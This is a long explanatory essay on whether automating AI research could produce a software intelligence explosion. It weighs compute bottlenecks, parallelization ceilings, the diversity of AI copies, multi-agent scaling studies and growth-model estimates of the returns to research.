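If C and F both grow ten-million-fold, E stays the same. So the history of AI since AlexNet doesn't show that progress can continue when labor grows enormously and E does not. Davidson guesses that E has actually fallen a little at the leading companies, because their largest runs have grown faster than their total compute. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if a company raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million, it can still spend half of the $100 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of full size.

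Greenblatt supposes that training AutomatedCorp's AI researchers took about 10^28 arithmetic operations. At the chip speed his examples imply, 10 million H100-years would be enough for about 29 such runs, or some 2,900 near-frontier experiments. NormalCorp would have 1.4 researcher-years for each experiment, and AutomatedCorp about 3,400. AutomatedCorp's figure ignores the fifth of its compute that Greenblatt sets aside for running the AI researchers. A team with 3,400 researcher-years would surely plan an experiment better than one with 1.4, but it is hard to believe that it would learn anything like 2,400 times as much from the result.

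Greenblatt replied that he didn't understand the objection well and had low confidence in his answers. His first answer was that the objection holds only if small experiments reveal very little about large models, which he found somewhat implausible. Davidson asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such models might have been too weak for the experiments to show anything.

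Greenblatt also answered that AutomatedCorp could work on smaller models, trained with about 10^25 operations, a thousandth of the previous scale. It could then run a thousand times as many experiments near that scale. He estimated that the company would need a bit over four years' worth of algorithmic progress just to get back to the level of its existing AIs. Davidson agreed that this strategy was plausible if progress at the smaller scale was fast enough.

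By the numbers, this looks better than either of them claimed. With the smaller target, AutomatedCorp could run about 2.9 million near-frontier experiments, with 3.4 researcher-years of work for each. That is not far from NormalCorp's 1.4, so its ratio of labor to experiments would be roughly normal again. It would recover the lost four years in under three months at 20 times the normal pace, or in about five months at 10 times.

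The smaller models need not be as weak as GPT-2 either. Greenblatt assumes that by this time a model comparable to GPT-4 takes only about 5 × 10^22 operations to train, while an experiment at 1% of the new scale would use 10^23, about twice that. Davidson's question about GPT-2 then matters less, because even the small experiments would use models that can follow instructions and use tools. Those models could still be too weak to reveal the next important idea if it works only in more capable systems. The quick recovery also depends on the same speed-up that is in dispute.

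Other participants disagreed about how well discoveries carry over from small models to large ones. One wrote that researchers have published many ideas that looked promising at small scales but did not help, or did harm, at larger ones. This participant guessed, without inside knowledge, that companies usually test a new algorithm within a factor of 100 of its final compute. Someone replied that, in its strong form, this view would make all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to much larger future systems. Yet companies still use the transformer, the network design behind language models, which researchers invented when models were far smaller.

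In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, combined three improvements whose benefits don't depend on large amounts of compute. Together they made even a small model as good as one trained with about 3.5 times the compute. Advances that do depend on compute can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only to developers with enough of it, and Epoch puts the transformer in that range. This gives some support to Davidson's objection, since the most valuable discoveries seem to help mainly large models. Researchers might still detect such a discovery in small models if its benefit grows steadily over several sizes, because they could then predict its effect in a larger one.

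Statistical work hasn't settled how easily research labor can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, labor and compute replace each other easily. In the second, which assumes that what matters is experiments at the frontier scale, labor can hardly replace compute at all. More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence on compute "mixed". It says the limited data rule out a software-driven runaway if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they must.

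Davidson himself doesn't think the objection succeeds. He argues in his own post that if the number of near-frontier experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly over the past decade as that number fell. Greenblatt's 20 still looks too precise for an argument that rests on readers' intuitions about SlowCorp, and even his lower figure of 10 depends on a company whose failings come partly from unsuitable methods. The view that AutomatedCorp would progress no faster than NormalCorp would be much harder to defend. A company limited to a fixed number of large experiments still has to choose which ones to run, and the eight researchers in the survey evidently thought that better people alone would make a big difference.

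## A very large population of identical researchers

AutomatedCorp's researchers were faster and better than ordinary staff as well as more numerous, so the example can't show what numbers alone would do. Suppose instead that an AI thinks no faster or better than a human researcher, but a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. This kind of workforce may be easier to build, since computing power has grown much faster than chip speed.

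### The Duplicator and other worlds of copies

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks into it. Each copy is an adult with the original's memories and skills, or those the original had at an earlier date. Copies cost something to make, but there is no limit on their number. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, could run every experiment she has no time for, and others could become physicists or computer scientists.

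Karnofsky expects this to cause explosive economic growth, because more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. He thinks growth accelerated this way through much of history, until richer families began to have fewer children. The Duplicator would restore the loop. In his example, 100 people each produce one unit of resources, each new copy takes ten units to make, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. If ideas increase in proportion to people, output takes over four years to double at first, but grows about 2.5-fold between the fifteenth year and the sixteenth. He suggests that the real economy, which now doubles every few decades, could double every year or even every month until it ran short of some natural resource.

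In this example, ideas never get harder to find, and no two people have the same one. Karnofsky says in a note that technology speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Duplicate ideas are a bigger problem for copies than for children.

Robin Hanson described a similar world in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that companies learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI. Employers then copy the most productive people, so a few hundred originals supply most of the workforce, and the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson's emulated workers also typically run much faster than people, so his forecast doesn't isolate the effect of copying either.

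Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to AI by imagining millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even though no single system exceeds human level. They calculate that another decade of present trends would multiply effective computing power ten-billion-fold, which in principle could turn every AI that can run today into a population larger than humanity. They add that more advanced AIs might each need much more compute, which would reduce the number.

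### What copies can do that a human team cannot

A new employee needs years of education and then months to learn how a particular laboratory works, while a copied AI already knows what the original knew. If one AI spends a month mastering a company's code and past experiments, the company can then make 10,000 copies that all have that knowledge. Teaching the same things to 10,000 people, at a month each, would take about 833 person-years.

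Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can also pool what they learn afterward. Because the copies have the same internal structure, training can average the changes that different experiences would make to each of them and apply the result to all. This doesn't fully replace a copy's own experience, because a record of what another agent did may not be enough for learning how to make decisions.

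A company can also stop a copy, save its state and restart it later. It can train one specialist, run thousands of copies while there is work for them, and then use the chips for something else. Saved states also partly answer Hall's worry about a mind that gets stuck in its ways. The company could go back to a version saved before the researcher got stuck and give it notes on what failed, instead of letting one researcher run for centuries.

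Large human organizations need layers of managers because no one can listen to everybody. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every employee. If a million copies each wrote a 200-word report every day, they would produce about 2,000 books' worth of text, or one book every 43 seconds. Current models can already read several books in seconds. It is less clear whether one mind could combine a million reports into a sensible plan.

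### How many researchers a field can use at once

Growth models usually assume that a field can always go faster if it gets enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. Trammell develops the model behind the argument in his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

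His argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second research team that designs the same robot adds almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first design. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

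He calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. The research effort that counts, E, is then the scarcer of two things:

E = min(R, P)

R is the supply of researchers and other inputs, and P is how much of that supply current parallelization technology can use. If a field can use at most 100,000 researchers, increasing their number from 1,000 to 100,000 helps a great deal, but a further increase to 10 million doesn't help at all.

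The parallelization penalty that Greenblatt and Lifland used has no such ceiling. With an exponent of 0.3, a million times as many researchers do 63 times as much work, and a billion times as many do about 500 times as much. Each further gain takes more researchers than the last, but adding researchers always increases the amount of work done. Trammell's example of a robot factory shows why this is unrealistic. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet if the job normally takes a year, an exponent of 0.3 implies that about five quadrillion times as many engineers could finish it in ten minutes.

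The factory shows that a ceiling exists but not how high it is. The problem can also be described without a hard limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would take on the most divisible tasks first, leaving newcomers with work that is harder to share. The exponent would then fall gradually as the population grew.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than an inability to use them. If he is right, almost all past research took place below the ceiling, so neither economists nor people who expect copies to be useless can estimate the ceiling's height from past data.

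Trammell describes two sources of delay in AI research. The first is that much of the computation in a training run can't begin until earlier computation has finished. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is that a company can't try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

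The other delay comes from coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread out over promising directions. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AIs than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. He therefore allows for a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a field can use when AIs replace people. But that number would still be finite, and raising it further is a research problem with the same two delays.

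### When the ceiling prevents a runaway

In the usual models of recursive self-improvement, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Trammell adds that it also depends on how quickly P rises, and he distinguishes three cases.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run and makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year, and that the researchers the company can put to use add to progress in proportion to their number.

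| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | First four doublings, in years | Limit date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (every copy is useful) | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 4 years |
| 1.7 times | 1, 0.88, 0.78, 0.69 | 8.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1.2 times | 1, 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 | none |

The top row is Trammell's case in which parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, so the usual result holds. In the second row, the technology improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but still faster than the problems get harder, and the explosion comes later. In the third, it improves only as fast as the problems get harder. Automation may raise the rate of progress once, but progress then continues at a steady exponential pace. In the last row, which goes beyond his three cases, the population of researchers still doubles every time, but progress slows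 because the company can use too few of them.

Trammell says these limits add an unknown to the forecast, one that hardly anyone has studied. He doesn't claim they will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, and he still expects automation to accelerate research greatly. The ceiling would support the stall argument only if it were close to the number of human researchers already at work, and nothing in his model implies that.

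### A hundred Einsteins

Copies of one AI are also more likely than people to have the same idea. Trammell says that even if every copy of a model were as smart as Einstein, they would share the same biases. He thinks quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed deeply about the theory.

Hall's answer to the bootstrap fallacy relied on scientists in a community having different biases, so it is harder to apply to a million copies with the same biases. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far copies of one language model, perhaps with different instructions, can achieve more as a group than the sum of their separate efforts. They note that current AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel, since their specialization is often superficial.

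Recent measurements suggest that AI ideas are less varied than human ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared ideas that people and language models produced from the same starting material. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and relied heavily on combining existing work. The result held across model families and scientific fields.

A smaller test gives a sense of what this could mean for a large population. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), the model Claude Haiku suggested one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, taking that researcher's background into account. Four of the 24 fell into groups with repeated ideas. If these were two pairs, the model produced 22 different ideas. When n copies each draw one idea at random from a pool of M equally likely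 ones, the expected number of different ideas is

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

For 24 draws to give 22 different ideas, M has to be about 131. A hundred copies would then find about 70 different ideas, and a thousand would find nearly all 131, each between seven and eight times on average. The sample is far too small for 131 to be a reliable estimate, and a real pool would contain many rare ideas that only a large population would find. But the calculation shows how a little repetition among two dozen researchers can become a great deal among thousands.

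A company that checks ideas one at a time might not notice this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a thousand ideas may each count as novel compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. Detecting the repetition requires measuring the collection as a whole.

Mixing models from different companies may not add much variety, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that their ideas also resembled one another and leaned strongly toward digital technology. These findings need a comparison with people, who also follow fashions. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) criticizes ordinary diversity scores because they don't show whether models crowd around the same ideas more than people do. The comparison of human and AI research ideas avoids this objection, so it is the best evidence here.

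The copies may not stay identical. Trammell thinks companies could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. Karnofsky's copies of Doudna would also become different from one another if they spent years in different fields. But this kind of variety takes time and training, so a company can't create it as quickly as it creates copies.

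### What happens when researchers add more agents

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 16 agents on benchmark questions. Adding identical agents raised accuracy at first, but it soon leveled off. Two agents with different designs could match or beat 16 identical ones.

They explain this by counting "effective channels", or independent sources of useful information. Two agents that reason in the same way provide one channel between them. Let K be the number of channels and α the chance that a new channel supplies some of the evidence still missing. In their model, the expected share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

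(1 − α)^K

With α at 0.5, one channel leaves at most half the uncertainty and four leave at most about 6%. Sixteen agents that amount to one channel are no better than one agent by this measure. Giving the agents different instructions can help somewhat. When 16 agents voted on answers to a set of mathematics problems, assigning them different personas raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answering benchmark questions is very different from doing research.

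*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with teams of up to four in 260 set-ups, using stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tasks that took many steps. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so the single agent could take more steps. The table gives rounded average scores for some of the tasks.

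| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. In the crafting game, each step depended on the last, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was practically zero. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the work.

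Two studies from June 2026 found that performance rises and then falls as teams of agents grow. *MECoBench* tested one to five agents in simulated physical environments and found this pattern, although teams did better than single agents on the more complex tasks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* tested teams whose agents all used the same model, and found that the amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number. For one model, accuracy on logical reasoning fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

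A sensible organization would not have every agent communicate with every other, since ten agents form 45 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. Adding agents also doesn't have to lower performance, because a manager can leave surplus agents idle or give them another project. The declines are therefore better evidence of poor coordination than of a permanent limit. In Trammell's terms, P is low now, but someone may find a way to raise it.

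None of these experiments comes near the population sizes in the thought experiments. Trammell proposes a more direct experiment, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same fixed period to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

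### Ten copies or one mind ten times as fast

Ten copies and one mind at ten times human speed do the same amount of thinking in a day, but they can't always finish the same project by the same date. Let W be the total work in a project, measured in days of human thinking, and let L be the length of its longest chain of steps that must come in order. With n copies at s times human speed, the project takes at least

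max(W/(ns), L/s) days

The first term is the time needed to do all the work if it divides perfectly. The second is the time needed to complete the chain, which doesn't depend on n. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of thinking, of which 200 form a chain.

| Workforce | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 1,000 days |
| 10 copies | 200 days |
| 1,000 copies | 200 days |
| One mind at 10 times human speed | 100 days |
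| 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 20 days |

In the crafting game, one of Kim and colleagues' agents, working alone, built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents contributed only messages. A single agent thinking ten times as fast would have gone through the same three steps sooner.

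Better organization can't remove every sequence of dependent steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) discusses problems that appear to be inherently serial, such as predicting a physical system in which each state depends on the one before. One researcher can't usefully start on the thousandth state while another is still working out the first.

A fast enough mind can imitate ten copies by working on each one's task in turn, so it should never do worse than they do on work that requires only thinking. Yet Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents beat a single agent at financial analysis, even with the same amount of computing. The single agent explored one lead after another without enough breadth. A better-organized agent could presumably have divided its time as the team divided its members, but present agents evidently don't always do so. Copies can also keep separate bodies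 of material in mind, while a single agent has to fit everything into one working memory. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment.

The value of speed relative to copies therefore depends on how long the chains in AI research are. Trammell's paper suggests looking for an answer in the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently of one another, a large team could have found them at the same time. If many are useful only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

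The same distinction matters for Genewein and colleagues' claim about millions or billions of human-level systems. Such a population could finish the 200-day chain in two days if it ran at 100 times human speed, but at human speed it would still need 200 days, however many copies took part.

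## Growth models in which better software means more researchers

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. This loop is the formal version of the reply to the stall argument, because every researcher in it can remain exactly as good as a human. Economists use growth models to work out whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

### The loop in its simplest form

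Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They begin with an AI that can do every task in AI software research. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. They estimated that the number for a leading model of early 2025 was probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

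They also warn that if the first such AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, about the staff of a large AI company. The stall argument would then be nearly right at first, but it would become weaker as the software needed less computing power.

Their toy model leaves out quality and speed. Every AI writes one paper a month, and the papers only reduce the computing power needed to run each AI. At first the chips hold one AI, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The chips then hold two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, as in the example used for Trammell's ceiling, infinitely many doublings fit into eight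 months. Eth and Davidson call this second outcome a software intelligence explosion.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a more recent version of the loop, in which AIs become better and faster at research as well as more numerous. The toy model is more useful against the stall argument because it shows that numbers alone can produce either outcome.

### What the returns to research determine

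Let S be software efficiency and C the cumulative research effort. With suitable units, the returns to research, r, are the exponent in

S = C^r

To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

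| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Limit date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 37 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | none |

If r is 1.2, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 25 months, and the tenth doubling takes about six weeks. If r is 0.7, progress keeps slowing, and efficiency rises about 28-fold in 37 months.

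Even in the slowing case, progress could still be substantial. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month, an r of 0.7 would bring about a 30-fold gain in a little under a year. They guess that this is similar to the present yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined. The AI population grows by itself, but people have had to keep enlarging the field because a fixed number of human researchers would do much worse. Even with r at 1.2, each doubling would take them 1.8 times as long as the last.

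Speed and starting numbers affect how long the first doubling takes, but not the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings. If the AIs think ten times as fast and nothing else delays them, the limit date in the second row moves from 37 months to under four. With r at 0.7, the same tenfold speed shortens every doubling, but each still takes 35% longer than the one before.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. Its central quantity, R, divides the extra research productivity that an improvement brings by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify over later generations if R exceeds 1, and greater baseline effort changes the pace without changing R. The model also has a delay, τ, between making an improvement and having a successor that can use it. However fast the research becomes,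 the rate at which improvements amplify can't exceed

ln R / τ

With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement would take at least ten months to double. Very fast thinkers would therefore gain less and less from more speed unless they also shortened the delay.

Much of that delay is training time. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten it by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the new model. They think training time is more likely to delay a runaway than to prevent it. But this requires each round to be shorter than the last, and they concede that methods with short training times may not be good enough.

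### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed the loop running without people, but economists can estimate r from human research by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last, if AIs did the research |
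|---|---|---|
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |

They consider the computer vision estimate the most relevant of these, but its range, from 0.8 to 2.4, is consistent with both runaway growth and growth that fizzles out. The estimate also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one.

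Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate because it omits improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better supporting software, which could as much as double r. They raise it again, perhaps by another factor of two, for abilities that earlier systems lacked at any price, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, they cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers always had growing amounts of computing to help them discover algorithms, whereas the hardware in the loop stays fixed. These adjustments are largely judgment, and they are as big as the original estimate. The final range covers nearly everything in the earlier table, from doublings that each take twice as long as the last to a limit date in 14 months.

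An r estimated from head counts already includes the parallelization penalty for human researchers, but not a hard ceiling on the number of useful researchers, of the kind Trammell describes. r also can't stay above 1 indefinitely, because more research brings no improvement once software reaches the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above the human level. They point out that the first AIs able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

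A later paper on the same loop, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Progress is measured at the recent overall pace, which includes gains from more compute, but the explosion would have to achieve all of it through software.

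### Compute as a second input

The simple loop treats research as labor alone. To include experiments, Davidson takes a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, all measured relative to today. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at 0.5. The parameter ρ, which resembles θ in Jones's model of research tasks, determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here equals 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the ratio of labor to compute.

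If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With compute fixed at 1, the pace of progress can then never exceed

α^(1/ρ)

If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 32, however many there are and however fast or brilliant they are, because speed, copies and quality all enter the formula through L.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
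|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Once progress gets near the limit, adding researchers no longer helps. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, just as it would with a fixed number of people. So a company could progress 30 times as fast as today for a while without runaway growth.

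Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100. Epoch researchers had used an estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, to argue that any runaway in software would soon fizzle out. Davidson gives many reasons not to apply such estimates to AI research. The studies mostly cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while a runaway would multiply it by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

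Economists find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AIs might do this in days or weeks. Better algorithms also allow more experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so compute isn't quite the fixed input it is in the formula. AI researchers have several possible routes to improvement, including small experiments and better supporting software, and a shortage of compute stops the process only if it blocks all of them.

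These are good reasons to distrust the factory estimates, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson settles on a range of −0.2 to 0 largely because, after talking to AI researchers, he finds lower ceilings on the pace implausible. Anyone who expects a low ceiling has no reason to accept that range. He also says the choice within this range matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Yet with a thousand times the labor, the pace is 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other, which is enough to matter to a company in its first year of automation.

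He estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, better algorithms alone could within a year have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### The same data with opposite results

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the factory estimates with data from AI companies. If labor can easily replace compute (σ above 1), a runaway is possible provided software improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and a runaway requires each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a constant human workforce would cause a runaway. They consider this fairly implausible.

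They inferred σ from what companies bought. A company that wants the most research for its money will change its mix of compute, K, and people, H, as wages, w, and the price of compute, p, change:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labor and compute can easily replace each other and the pace has no upper limit.

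They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than compute became cheaper. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on them, as firms do with an input they can't replace. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers would not speed up progress at all unless the company could also run more experiments.

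The second result is hard to accept literally, because it would mean that a company with a fixed number of large experiments gains nothing from having better people choose them. The first version also has a problem, because if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

We can't tell from the data which of them is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with one part for research to three for training, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is an input whose effect they wanted to measure. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year is that nine-tenths of its research and development compute went to experiments and one-tenth to final training runs, which makes the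 research-to-training ratio 27 times as high. If the ratio they used was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade.

### How much a better model has to help

These models start from an AI that can do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

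(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. In Eth and Davidson's loop, doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have recently grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, doubling the effective computing behind a model has added about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, each 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point.

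They estimate that the actual gain was only about 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and the estimate assumes that AI made engineers four times as productive over that period. That fourfold figure rests on Anthropic employees' own estimates and is probably too high. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% needed.

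However, this comparison depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of these estimates implies, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI systems went from doubtful help to considerable help. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have raised productivity by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because they think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the gain in an engineer's productivity overstates the effect on research as a whole, because labor is only one of the inputs to research. In a note for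 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also holds compute fixed, but better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this second loop and find that it makes acceleration easier to sustain, though it works more slowly than the software loop.

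### Where quality enters

Most of these models describe research with a single number, so a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts Eth and Davidson's model in this category, along with the 2025 model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Research taste fits easily into such a model as a multiplier. If a company runs the same number of experiments but each is twice as informative, it makes twice the progress.

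Two members of that project, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, conducted the small survey that estimated a sixfold gain from replacing median researchers with top ones. To get the same gain only by adding median researchers, a company would need about 13 times as many if the parallelization exponent is 0.7, and 88 times as many if it is 0.4. On these figures, even a difference in ability within the human range can matter as much as a large number of copies.

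Cunningham and colleagues offer another exchange rate between quality and number. They treat the AI workforce as

N = K × C^γ

where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers and C is their capability. Older research on trading training compute against running compute suggests that one more point on the Epoch index is worth between 16% and 35% more copies. If this is right, the 15% threshold is very demanding. Under their assumptions, the effect of one more point on research effort is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AIs. That share would have to be at least half, even at the more favorable rate. Companies publish almost nothing about it.

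Tadepalli objects in principle to exchange rates of this kind because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding students doesn't help if none of them could have the idea, which is the same problem as with Walsh's dog.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, until the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks. A runaway therefore needs returns above 1 on each.

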